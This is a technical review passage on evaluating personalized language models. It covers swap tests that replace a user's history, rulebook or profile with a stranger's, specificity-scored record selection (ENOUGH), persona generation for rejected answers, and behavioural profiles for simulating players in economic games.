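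*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) presents an AI research assistant that infers a profile from a scientist's chosen papers, suggests ways to tailor a report, and writes it. In interviews, 21 researchers who used it found 73% of the profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory. They also pointed out faults that automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that exaggerated their expertise or applied a detail from one paper to all of their work. AI judges asked to predict the researchers' ratings never did better than always guessing the most common rating.

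## Swapping in another user's history

A wrong-user swap would have made many of the studies so far easier to interpret, but it can also mislead. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tested the swap on a task where a model sorts news articles into categories. Replacing a user's history with a random stranger's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, although the user's own history had raised it by only 2.3.

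A stranger's history usually covers different topics from the user's. Suppose the model has to categorise an article about a parliamentary budget debate. If the user's earlier articles are about elections and the stranger's are about cooking, swapping in the stranger's history can lead the model to the wrong category. Accuracy falls, but another person's history of election articles might have worked as well as the user's own.

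### The replacement histories

The task is an old version of LaMP-2, one of the tests in the LaMP collection. It has 15 categories and 1,605 test articles from 323 users, each with a history of six articles. A trained network compresses the history into eight lists of numbers, and a frozen language model with 3 billion parameters takes them as input along with the new article.

Romanova and colleagues trained this system on users' own histories three times, with different random seeds. They then kept each trained system fixed and changed only the history it received:

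- **Random user:** the history of another user picked at random.
- **Similar user:** the history of another real user, with the pairs chosen to make the swapped histories as alike as possible overall.
- **Composite:** six articles taken from other users and selected so that, on average, their text resembles the user's history. A stricter version also matches the category of each article.
- **Categories only:** the names of the six articles' categories, without the articles.
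- **Hidden history:** no history at testing, although the system always had one in training.

They also trained a separate model that never received a history, in training or in testing.

| History at testing | Accuracy (%) | Loss compared with own history (points) |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 79.4 | |
| Composite, matched on text and categories | 78.4 | 0.9 |
| Composite, matched on text | 78.2 | 1.2 |
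| Similar user's | 75.8 | 3.6 |
| Random user's | 69.2 | 10.1 |
| User's own categories only | 76.7 | 2.7 |
| Random user's categories only | 68.0 | 11.4 |
| Hidden | 74.5 | 4.8 |
| None, with a model trained without history | 77.1 | 2.3 |

More than 99% of the outputs were valid category names in every condition, so the losses don't come from malformed answers.

### Separating the gain from the harm

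The model trained without history plays the role of the population model here. With $p_u$ for the user's own history and $p_v$ for a stranger's, the loss from a swap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A(u,p_u)-A(u,p_v)}_{\text{swap loss}} = \underbrace{A(u,p_u)-A_{\text{pop}}(u)}_{\text{personal gain}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{pop}}(u)-A(u,p_v)}_{\text{harm from the wrong history}}.$$

For the random swap, the loss of 10.1 points consists of a gain of 2.3 and a harm of 7.9 (the figures are rounded). The stranger's history therefore caused 78% of the loss, and that share doesn't measure how useful the user's own history was.

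Hiding the history only at testing is misleading for a different reason. The system had a history for every training example, so it learned to rely on one. With the history hidden it scored 74.5%, while the model trained without history scored 77.1%. The apparent gain of 4.8 points therefore combines the real gain of 2.3 points with 2.6 points that the system lost because it wasn't trained to work without a history.

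Even the 2.3-point gain is somewhat uncertain, because it compares two separately trained models. When Romanova and colleagues trained a related model twice with the same seed, the two runs differed in accuracy by one point. But the gain was similar for all three seeds, at 2.1, 2.1 and 2.6 points.

### How much of the loss comes from topic

Most of the accuracy lost in the swap seems to come from the other user's history covering the wrong subjects. When the system was given only category names, accuracy was 8.7 points higher with the user's own six categories than with a random user's. That is 86% of the 10.1-point difference between the full histories. The comparison is rough because the system had not trained on bare category names.

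The results for individual articles fit this explanation. Compared with hiding the user's history, showing it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the correct category appeared somewhere in that history and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when it didn't. When the correct category appeared in the similar user's history but not in the user's own, accuracy was 4.6 points higher with the similar user's history than with the user's own.

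Matching the content removed most of the loss. Whether the replacement articles came from one person also seemed to make little difference. Romanova and colleagues built a second composite from several people's articles that was only about as close to the user's history as the similar user's history was. The loss was 3.5 points with this composite, compared with 3.6 with the similar user's history.

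Replacing a user's history with the composite matched on text and categories still lowered the score by 0.9 points. One estimate of the uncertainty gives an interval of 0.1 to 1.8 points, and another, based only on the three seeds, gives −0.3 to 2.1. With this composite, the score was still 1.4 points higher than that of the model trained without history, so other people's articles could provide more than half of the 2.3-point gain from the user's own history. The rest could come from a personal trait or from details of topic that the matching missed.

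Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*, had already tried to separate topic from person by giving a model items from other users' histories that were relevant to the question. This helped on two LaMP tasks and hurt on four, while relevant items from the user's own history helped on almost all of them. The difference could mean that the person matters more than the topic, but the other users' items may also have been less relevant, because they came from a random pool no larger than one average history. Wu and colleagues also found that a user's past film tags worked better without the film descriptions. As with the news categories, much of the useful information was in which labels the user tended to need.

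### Users who were absent from training

All 323 test users also appear in the benchmark's training data, with earlier articles, so a system can learn to recognise a person from their history and recall that person's usual categories. Knowing these categories helps in this task. Guessing each user's most frequent category from the training data is right 67.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for always guessing the most common category overall.

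Romanova and colleagues therefore split the users into two halves, trained on one half at a time, and tested on both. The table shows the gain in points from using the user's own history instead of each alternative, with 95% intervals.

| Alternative to the user's own history | Users seen in training | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Random user's | 11.0 (8.0 to 14.1) | 7.9 (5.4 to 10.4) |
| Similar user's | 3.2 (0.9 to 5.7) | 0.65 (−1.1 to 2.2) |
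| Composite, matched on text and categories | −0.1 (−1.2 to 1.0) | −0.4 (−1.5 to 0.5) |
| Hidden | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.6) | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |

For unseen users, using their own history instead of a similar user's improved performance by 0.65 points, with an interval that includes zero. Swapping in a random user's history still lowered performance by 7.9 points, even though users' own histories added only 0.8 points compared with hiding them. The true personal gain may be even smaller, because hiding a history at test time tends to inflate the figure, but this is a guess because no model was trained without history for these split groups. The intervals are also consistent with a benefit of about 2 points.

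Another experiment suggests how a system could come to depend on someone else's history. Romanova and colleagues trained it with each user permanently assigned a similar stranger's history. Its accuracy was 78.9%, almost the same as with real histories. When they then gave users their own histories back, accuracy fell to 76.1%. A swap test on this system would have shown a clear loss from replacing the familiar history, even though that history belonged to the wrong person. Perhaps the stranger's articles only helped the system identify the user, or perhaps the system had adapted to the strangers' topics. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

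A small trial on the current version of LaMP-2, a film-tagging task, also used unseen users. Accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with the history hidden. Accuracy therefore depended on having some history, but apparently not on whose it was. The trial had only one training run and did not include a model trained without history, so it is weaker evidence than the news results.

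### Why breakdowns by user are mostly noise

An average loss of 10 points could come from a few users who lose a lot or from many who lose a little. In the news results, the loss seems at first to be concentrated in a few users. The 10% of users whose accuracy changes most account for 51% of the total change, counting gains and losses alike. The Gini coefficient is 0.76, on a scale where 0 means everyone's change is the same size and values near 1 mean one person accounts for almost all of it.

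But each user has only about five test articles. With exactly five, each article is worth 20 points of a user's accuracy, so that accuracy can change by 0 or 20 points but never by the average of 10. Even if the swap affected everyone equally, chance would make some users look very sensitive to it and others unaffected.

Romanova and colleagues measured how much inequality chance alone would produce. They pooled the results for all articles and randomly reassigned them to users, keeping the number of results per user the same, and repeated this 2,000 times. The average Gini coefficient was again 0.76. The standard deviation of changes between users was slightly larger in the real data than in the shuffled data (32 points against 29), so users may differ a little, but five articles per user are far too few to identify which users do.

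### When similar users make the worst replacements

*PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) also swapped in users of graded similarity, but found the opposite pattern. The data come from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. The model reads a post with ten replies and has to find the one that earned the delta.

They first removed questions that a model could answer without knowing the author. Two small language models tried each question ten times without the author's history. A question stayed only if each model ranked the right reply first in at most 30% of its attempts and in its top three in at most half. This removed 194 questions and left 133, from 41 authors.

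The filter is a sensible way to remove consensus cases, but like the last filter in PersonalRewardBench, it may keep questions that people agree on but that are hard for AI models.

PRIME stores information about each author as a written summary and a set of small adjustments to the model's weights. Replacing both with another author's lowered every measure of accuracy. Accuracy fell most when the other author had written similar posts, and partly recovered as the replacement became less similar.

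Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang suggest that two Change My View authors can post about the same subjects and still find different arguments convincing. A similar author's adjustments then apply strongly to the post but in the wrong direction, whereas a very different author's barely apply, so the model mostly relies on its general judgment. This is plausible, and it would also explain the contrast with the news results, where a shared topic usually means a shared answer. If so, matching by topic doesn't always make a swap less disruptive, and a matched swap, like an unmatched one, can overstate the gain from personalization.

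The evidence for the pattern is thin, however. There are only 133 questions, so each is worth 0.75 points, and averaging ten runs on the same questions doesn't make up for the small sample. The study also compares PRIME with an untrained model, not with one trained on the same task without author information. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang report that PRIME still outperformed the untrained model when given a dissimilar author's profile, and they credit this to its training in reasoning. So at least some of its advantage doesn't depend on having the right author's profile.

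### Swapping rules instead of preferences

*Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, November 2026) describes a system that updates a written profile as a user makes new choices. The main difficulty is that those choices can be ambiguous. If a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars, they may be losing interest in fantasy, or they may just dislike drawing guides. The system therefore keeps uncertain interpretations in a separate buffer. It also writes a rulebook for each user, which covers things like how much evidence to require before changing their profile.

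To test whether the rulebooks were personal, Kim and colleagues replaced each one with a random user's throughout the test. None of the test users had appeared in training. On LaMP-2 film tagging, accuracy fell from 53.13% to 51.93%, and the losses on the other two tasks were also small. The result is less clear-cut when these losses are compared with the total benefit of having a rulebook.

| Task | Own rulebook | Another user's rulebook | System retrained without rulebooks | Share of the benefit lost in the swap |
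|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags (accuracy, %) | 53.1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 26% |
| Book ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.580 | 0.602 | 0.604 | 90% |
| Answers to questions (score from 0 to 1) | 0.416 | 0.400 | 0.397 | 81% |

For film tags, a stranger's rulebook kept about three quarters of the benefit, so most of its contents were probably good advice for anyone. For book ratings and answers, a stranger's rulebook was barely better than none. These figures are rough, because Kim and colleagues trained each version only once, and a different measure of error for book ratings puts the share of the benefit lost at 42% instead of 90%. Part of the loss may also come from the stranger's rules conflicting with the user's own profile and buffer, which stayed in place.

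The texts of different users' rulebooks had an average cosine similarity of 0.73 for book ratings, 0.62 for film tags and 0.43 for answers, where 1 means that two texts have the same representation. A single user's rulebooks at two successive points in time averaged 0.95, 0.81 and 0.96.

These figures are hard to interpret on their own. Rulebooks share a format and a vocabulary, which raises the similarity between users, much as the average personality profile made Tim and Ben look alike. High similarity over time is also expected, because the system edits an existing rulebook instead of writing a new one. The rulebooks for book ratings were the most similar, yet the swap still removed most of their benefit, as measured by average error, so similar rulebooks can apparently still differ in the few lines that matter.

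The rulebooks contain no preferences as such. They affect predictions only by changing what the system later writes in the profile, which may be one reason the losses were small.

### What a swap can and cannot establish

A loss of accuracy after a swap does not prove that the original profile was useful. A clear counterexample comes from short-video recommender systems that learn how much each user cares about a video's pictures, sound and text, and weight the three accordingly. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of setting such weights with a single set for everyone.

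On data from 27,285 users, one method was 0.69 points less accurate than the shared weights, and swapping its weights between users lowered accuracy by a further 4.64 points. In the equation above, the personal gain is −0.69 and the harm is 5.33. Someone who ran only the swap would have concluded that the method was strongly personal.

Zheng and colleagues traced the harm to the design of the model. It calculated the weights from the same list of numbers that stored the user's general tastes in videos, so the two had become entangled in training, and a stranger's weights no longer fitted the rest of the model. When they calculated the weights from a separate list, the swap loss fell to 0.02 points, and the method still did worse than the shared weights. They recommend reporting the gain over a shared model alongside the swap loss, and doubt any claim of personalization that rests on the swap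 alone. Romanova and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that the test should use unseen users and replacements with similar content. (*Less Is Personal*, another study from 2026, uses content-matched replacements as a training signal.)

A swap that causes no loss is more informative than one that does. If a random stranger's profile works as well as the user's own, the user's profile adds nothing specific to that user to the predictions, however personal it sounds. When the profile is written text and a capable judge has read it, the lack of a loss is strong evidence that the text is generic.

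Other explanations still have to be ruled out, such as the judge ignoring profiles altogether or nearly all the comparisons being consensus comparisons. On four other LaMP tasks, Romanova and colleagues found almost no difference between using the user's own history and using a random one. When the task was to choose which paper a researcher would cite, accuracy was 67.1% with the researcher's own history and 67.0% with a random one. They don't conclude that researchers all cite alike, because the training method may have failed to use the histories.

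Zheng and colleagues gave each user an artificial preference for pictures, sound or text. As they gradually strengthened it, the swap loss rose from 0.35 to 3.0 points. Their test could therefore detect personal weights when these existed, which makes the lack of a gain on the real data more convincing.

### From topics to preferences

The figures for news articles don't carry over directly to written preference profiles. A news category is itself a topic, so the topics in a user's history are direct evidence of the correct category. In a preference comparison, both answers respond to the same prompt, so a user's usual topics are much weaker evidence of which one they will prefer. Topic may therefore explain less of the loss from a swap. Irrelevant material can still do harm, as it did when Salemi and Zamani gave GPT-4o-mini a stranger's posts.

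Romanova and colleagues also used a different form of history, raw articles compressed into numbers rather than a written summary. Compression doesn't seem to explain their results, because an untrained language model that read the articles as ordinary text scored in the same order: 66.2% with the user's own history, 63.9% with a similar user's, 60.7% with none and 58.3% with a random user's. A summary could avoid much of the mismatch by leaving out the topics, but many of SynthesizeMe's personas mention topics, so they would still need a matched swap.

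A reward model trained with profiles risks recognising familiar users, especially if its training data include earlier choices by the test users, as they did for SynthesizeMe's population model with personas. This risk doesn't apply to a judge that works from a prompt and wasn't trained on its users' choices, because it has no way to recognise them.

*PERSONAJUDGE*, in which a language model imitates individual annotators, comes closest to a swap without the topic problem. The researchers supplied the conversations, so an annotator's record doesn't reflect the subjects that person likes to ask about. For each pair of answers, annotators could prefer either one or neither. Predictions based on the annotator's own past judgments were right 47.7% of the time for harmlessness and 51.5% for helpfulness, compared with 45.0% and 47.1% for predictions based on other annotators' judgments.

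These losses of 2.8 and 4.4 points are statistically significant, so the examples contained information about the individual. For harmlessness, the advantage grew from nothing with one example to about 4 points with eight, as expected if the model was learning about the person. For helpfulness, it was already about 4 points with one example and hardly grew with more.

Even so, the predictions were not significantly more accurate than always guessing the annotator's most frequent choice. Annotators differed widely in how often they preferred neither answer, and each annotator's rate was fairly stable between the two tasks. The personal information that remained after the swap may therefore largely reflect how readily someone calls two answers equal rather than what they like in an answer.

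## Profiles chosen for what sets a user apart

A wrong-user swap can reveal that a finished profile is generic. Several recent methods compare users while building the profile, so that it is less likely to include generic material.

One approach is to show a language model data from several users at once. *Measuring What Makes You Unique* (2025) groups users with similar data, picks the most central user in each group, and has a language model describe how a given user differs from these central users along a fixed list of dimensions. *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) lets the model choose the dimensions and reason for longer. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) argues that written comparisons extract differences poorly, partly because other users' records fill up the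 prompt. It instead represents each user as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from another.

*Less Is Personal* (September 2026) measures how much each piece of a user's profile helps and how much the equivalent piece from another user's profile would have helped.

### Scoring a record against a stranger's

In this method, called ENOUGH, a profile consists of the user's past records, such as earlier articles with the headlines the user gave them, rather than a written description. For each new request, a search tool retrieves up to 20 records. ENOUGH adds up to ten of them to the prompt, one at a time, and can stop at any point, even before adding the first.

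The training data include the correct output, such as the headline the user really wrote. Let $\ell(S)$ be the average log-probability per token (word or piece of a word) that a fixed language model gives to this output when the prompt contains profile $S$. The gain over an empty profile is

$$g(S) = \ell(S) - \ell(\varnothing).$$

A profile can produce a high gain without being personal, because a good example of a headline can help the model write headlines for any user. ENOUGH therefore matches each record in the profile with three records from other users that are similar in subject, length and relevance to the request. The matching ignores what those users did, such as the headlines they wrote.

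Let $S_{-r}$ be the profile without record $r$, and $S_r^{(k)}$ the profile with the $k$-th stranger's record in its place. The specificity of record $r$ is

$$\rho_r = \big[\ell(S)-\ell(S_{-r})\big]_+ - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\big[\ell(S_r^{(k)})-\ell(S_{-r})\big]_+,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if positive and zero otherwise. The specificity of the whole profile, $p(S)$, is the average of $\rho_r$ over its records if $g(S)>0$, and zero if not. The full score is

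$$J(S) = \bar g(S) + \beta\,\bar p(S) - \lambda\, c(S).$$

The bars mean that the method divides each quantity by its typical size for the task. The term $c(S)$ is the number of tokens the profile adds to the prompt, as a fraction of a fixed budget. In the main experiments, $\beta$ is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.10.

An invented example with one-record profiles shows how this works. Each record has a cost of 0.2, and the example skips the rescaling.

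| User's record | Gain | Gains from three strangers' records | Specificity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear headline for a similar story | 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |
| A headline phrased as a question, as this user often does | 0.20 | 0.06, 0, −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| No record | 0 | | 0 | 0 |

The clear headline gets no specificity credit because any similar stranger's headline would have helped as much. It still scores higher than an empty profile because the ordinary gain counts in full. The objective therefore favours specific records over equally helpful generic ones but doesn't exclude the generic ones. The baseline is also only the same language model without a profile, not a population model.

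Requiring $g(S)$ to be positive prevents profiles that do more harm than good from earning a bonus. Suppose one record misleads the model and lowers $\ell$ by 0.30, and a second record raises it by 0.10. If strangers' records in the second position would not raise $\ell$ at all, the second record has a specificity of 0.10, even though the user would be better off with no profile. Without the condition, this profile would earn a bonus for being less harmful than the alternatives, which would repeat the mistake of treating a swap loss as a personal gain.

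Computing these scores requires the correct output, which isn't available when the system is in use. The program therefore scores many possible profiles in advance and trains a small network to predict their scores. The network then selects records for new requests.

### How much of the gain was personal

ENOUGH outperformed all eight rival methods on six LaMP tasks. With the main language model, it beat the best rival by 1.5 percentage points on choosing citations, 1.8 on tagging films, and 0.5 points of word overlap on writing headlines.

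The controls replaced or rearranged the records in the profiles.

| Records in the prompt | Gain per token | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|
| User's own | 0.041 | 100% |
| Matched records from other users | 0.024 | 59% |
| User's own, with the actions shuffled between records | 0.018 | 44% |
| Random records from other users | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's whole profile | 0.005 | 12% |

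A gain of 0.041 makes each correct token about 4% more probable, which is a modest effect. Using matched strangers' records instead preserved nearly three fifths of that gain. On an index of task quality where the user's own profile scores 100, the strangers' records scored 99.1. Even when a method rewards specificity, most of the benefit can come from material that a similar stranger could have supplied.

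The comparison may somewhat understate the personal share, because it leaves out the 12.5% of records for which the matching didn't find three suitable replacements, and these may include the most unusual ones. On the other hand, shuffled records from the right user helped less than intact records from matched strangers, so much of the gain seems to come from having coherent examples of the task.

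Setting $\beta$ to zero, which removes the specificity term, significantly lowered task quality. Removing the length cost raised the quality index slightly, from 99.9 to 100.2, but it also lengthened the average profile from 512 to 741 tokens and made profiles more likely to produce a worse output than no profile at all. The output was worse than with no profile in 15% of cases with the full method, and in 32% with a simpler system that always supplied up to ten records.

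Three annotators also compared ENOUGH with PURPLE, a method that learns to select and order a fixed number of records. They judged 200 headlines and 200 paraphrased tweets without knowing which method produced which. ENOUGH won 58.7% of the overall comparisons on each task and tied 23–24%. For consistency with the user's style, it won about 61% and lost 18%. The annotators clearly preferred ENOUGH, but the two methods differ in several ways, including when they stop adding records. Comparing ENOUGH with a version that lacks the specificity term would show whether people notice that term's effect. The annotators also judged on behalf of other people, whose histories they could read.

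### Explaining the rejected answer

General merits such as clarity easily explain why most people prefer one answer, but not why someone would prefer the answer most people reject. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) have a language model explain both choices by writing two personas for each comparison, one for someone who would prefer the chosen answer and one for someone who would prefer the rejected answer. For example, most people might like a simple answer about taking brownies to a cake sale, while a practical person prefers the rejected answer because it covers packaging.

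To check the personas, GPT-4o read each one and predicted which answer that person would prefer. For personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, the prediction matched the intended answer 91% of the time, and accuracy was only 6 points lower when the intended answer was the rejected one. Rejected answers are the better test, because a judge that ignored the persona would probably pick the chosen answer anyway.

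Three PhD students rated a sample of 80 personas. They found the personas for both chosen and rejected answers plausible, but expected those for rejected answers to fit somewhat fewer people. In a dataset of advice questions, words such as "meticulous" were typical of personas for chosen answers, while "concise" and "to-the-point" were typical of those for rejected answers. A system that learns only from majority choices could miss a preference for brevity, even though that preference isn't unusual.

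However, the model is given both answers before it writes a persona, so it can turn a feature of the preferred answer into a trait of the person. Each persona also explains only one choice by an imaginary user. The 91% therefore shows that the explanations fit the choices, but not that they would predict a real person's next choice.

Balepur and colleagues then trained a small model to tailor its answers to personas, using only the chosen answers and their personas. An AI judge compared it with a model trained on the same kind of data without personas. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses; the rest were ties.

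| Data | Personalization, wins and losses | Quality, wins and losses | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice questions | 72.1 and 9.6 | 36.7 and 38.9 | +36.8 |
| Conversations with an assistant | 55.8 and 19.2 | 25.4 and 49.4 | +8.4 |
| Memory aids for vocabulary | 64.4 and 9.6 | 27.8 and 39.0 | +28.6 |

If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of wins on personalization and quality after dropping ties, the combined score reduces to $P + Q - 1$. The score can therefore be positive even when quality drops substantially. On the assistant conversations, the tailored model lost on quality almost twice as often as it won. Some of this loss is expected, because the judge didn't see the persona when it rated quality, and a short answer for someone who likes short answers may look incomplete to anyone else. But the ratings can't be used to separate this effect from a real decline in quality.

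In another test, both models received the persona. The tailored model's average advantage was about 23 points for personas based on rejected answers and 13 for those based on chosen ones. Balepur and colleagues conclude that ordinary training serves uncommon needs poorly. But most of the difference comes from the assistant conversations, and for the memory aids the advantage was larger with personas based on chosen answers.

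Eight students also wrote 144 personas and rated the answers. For advice questions, the tailored model's answers were significantly more personalized and addressed the question just as well. For the assistant conversations, they were slightly more personalized. The students stated their wishes outright, so this tested whether the model could follow a profile without having to infer it.

### A warning that the user may not be average

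A simpler precaution is to tell the profile writer not to assume ordinary tastes. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) warn the model that "this is not necessarily an average user who has typical preferences" and forbid it to invent preferences that the data don't support. The model has to group the user's choices by the values they suggest, draft a profile, then criticise and revise it.

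They tested the procedure on five invented users. GPT-4 Turbo made each user's choices by following a written profile. It then inferred new profiles from some of those choices, and a reward model used the new profiles to predict other choices. Average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 76.2% with one based on 32, and 80.3% with the original profile.

These inferred profiles were not generic. For two of the users, accuracy without a profile was 31% and 37%, because their tastes conflicted with the reward model's defaults. Profiles inferred from 32 choices raised both to about 76%. A profile that just asked for clear and helpful answers would probably have reinforced those defaults.

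But the experiment did not measure the effect of the warning, because every version of the instructions included it. The conditions also favoured specific profiles. Pitis and colleagues selected five users who disagreed with one another, and built every pair of answers so that changing the criteria would reverse the preference. A useful follow-up would repeat the test without the warning and with real users, including some with ordinary tastes, for whom the warning might make things worse.

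### Generic descriptions in simulated games

A good control for a specific profile is a generic text of the same length. Na, Zhu and colleagues used one in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (November 2026), a study of how well language models simulate people in three economic games. In one game players contribute to a shared fund, in another they bargain over chips, and in the third they request a sum of money and may earn a bonus that depends on another player's request.

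A language model read records of earlier players and scored their behavioural traits from 0 to 10, citing evidence for each score and leaving out traits without evidence. Na and colleagues then chose the single trait that most improved simulations of the earlier games. In the shared-fund game, that trait was how sharply a player cuts contributions after others behave badly. They tested the chosen traits on new players under new rules.

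The two controls described people from an unrelated persona library. One gave demographic details, and the other gave skills, interests and career goals, cut to the length of the one-trait profile. The table shows how each text changed the distance between simulated and real outcomes, compared with no profile. Negative numbers are improvements, and asterisks mark changes whose 95% interval excludes zero.

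| Game | Demographic text | Length-matched text | One-trait profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | +0.004 | −0.020 | −0.112* |
| Bargaining | −0.054* | −0.017 | −0.180* |
| Money request | −0.011 | −0.021* | −0.102* |

Generic text about unrelated people clearly improved two of the six simulations. The one-trait profile beat both generic texts in every game, but it also described people from the same experiments, so its advantage could come from the choice of trait, the choice of people, or both.

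The gains also apply to groups rather than individuals. In the money-request game, the one-trait profile improved the overall mix of requests across games with the same bonus rule, but within individual versions, simulations without a profile were closer to the real choices. The profile seems to have produced about the right variety of behaviour, but in the wrong versions of the game.

A trait supported by evidence was not always useful. Describing how readily players made promises worsened the simulations of the shared fund in both the earlier games and the new ones. Listing all the traits was not clearly better than using only the best one, and in bargaining it was significantly worse.

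### How a search for differences can invent them

Rewarding distinctiveness can replace generic profiles with ones that describe noise, because noise can also look distinctive. Suppose a user has no unusual tastes and makes ten choices between answers that differ in ten unrelated qualities, such as length and formality. If the choices are like coin tosses on each quality, there is an 11% chance that at least eight of the ten lean the same way on any one quality, and a 69% chance that this happens on at least one of the ten qualities. A profile writer looking for differences would therefore usually find one to report. The written profile may present this weak pattern without the discount that shrinkage would apply.

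A coherent profile can easily come from choices with no person behind them. To create fictional users, Pitis and colleagues took 20 sets of 20 comparisons, picked the preferred answer in each comparison at random, and had GPT-4 Turbo infer a profile from each set, using the instructions that forbid fabrication. Sixteen of the 20 profiles were definite enough that a model playing the user made the same choice at least 80% of the time when the order of the answers was reversed. This was a sensible way to create varied fictional users.

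Profiles that focus on what sets a user apart may also exaggerate those differences. Na and colleagues cite research in which models given demographic descriptions overstated differences between groups and understated variation within them. Adding detail may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya and Singla, 2026) reports that richer persona descriptions made simulated people less distinct and often less faithful to real ones. Training a model on uncommon choices can also make its answers worse. When Balepur and colleagues trained on rejected answers and their personas, their strongest training method often produced worse results than the version without personas. They suggest that the model learned the flaws that had led most users to reject those answers.

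ENOUGH has some protection against invention because it uses only real records and its training rewards choosing those that help predict what the user did. It could still give a distorted picture by choosing the one odd headline in a history of fifty. A written profile needs a similar check, such as testing each distinctive claim on choices the writer hasn't seen, though a user with only ten choices leaves few for testing.

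Users' reactions are also mixed. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), 20 participants ranked answers to ten workplace scenarios. Answers based on AI-inferred profiles ranked highest overall, but their lead over generic answers was not statistically significant. Nine participants strongly preferred the answers based on inferred profiles, and another nine had mixed or weak preferences. Answers based on participants' descriptions of themselves ranked lowest, so asking people what makes them different may not reliably solve the problem either.
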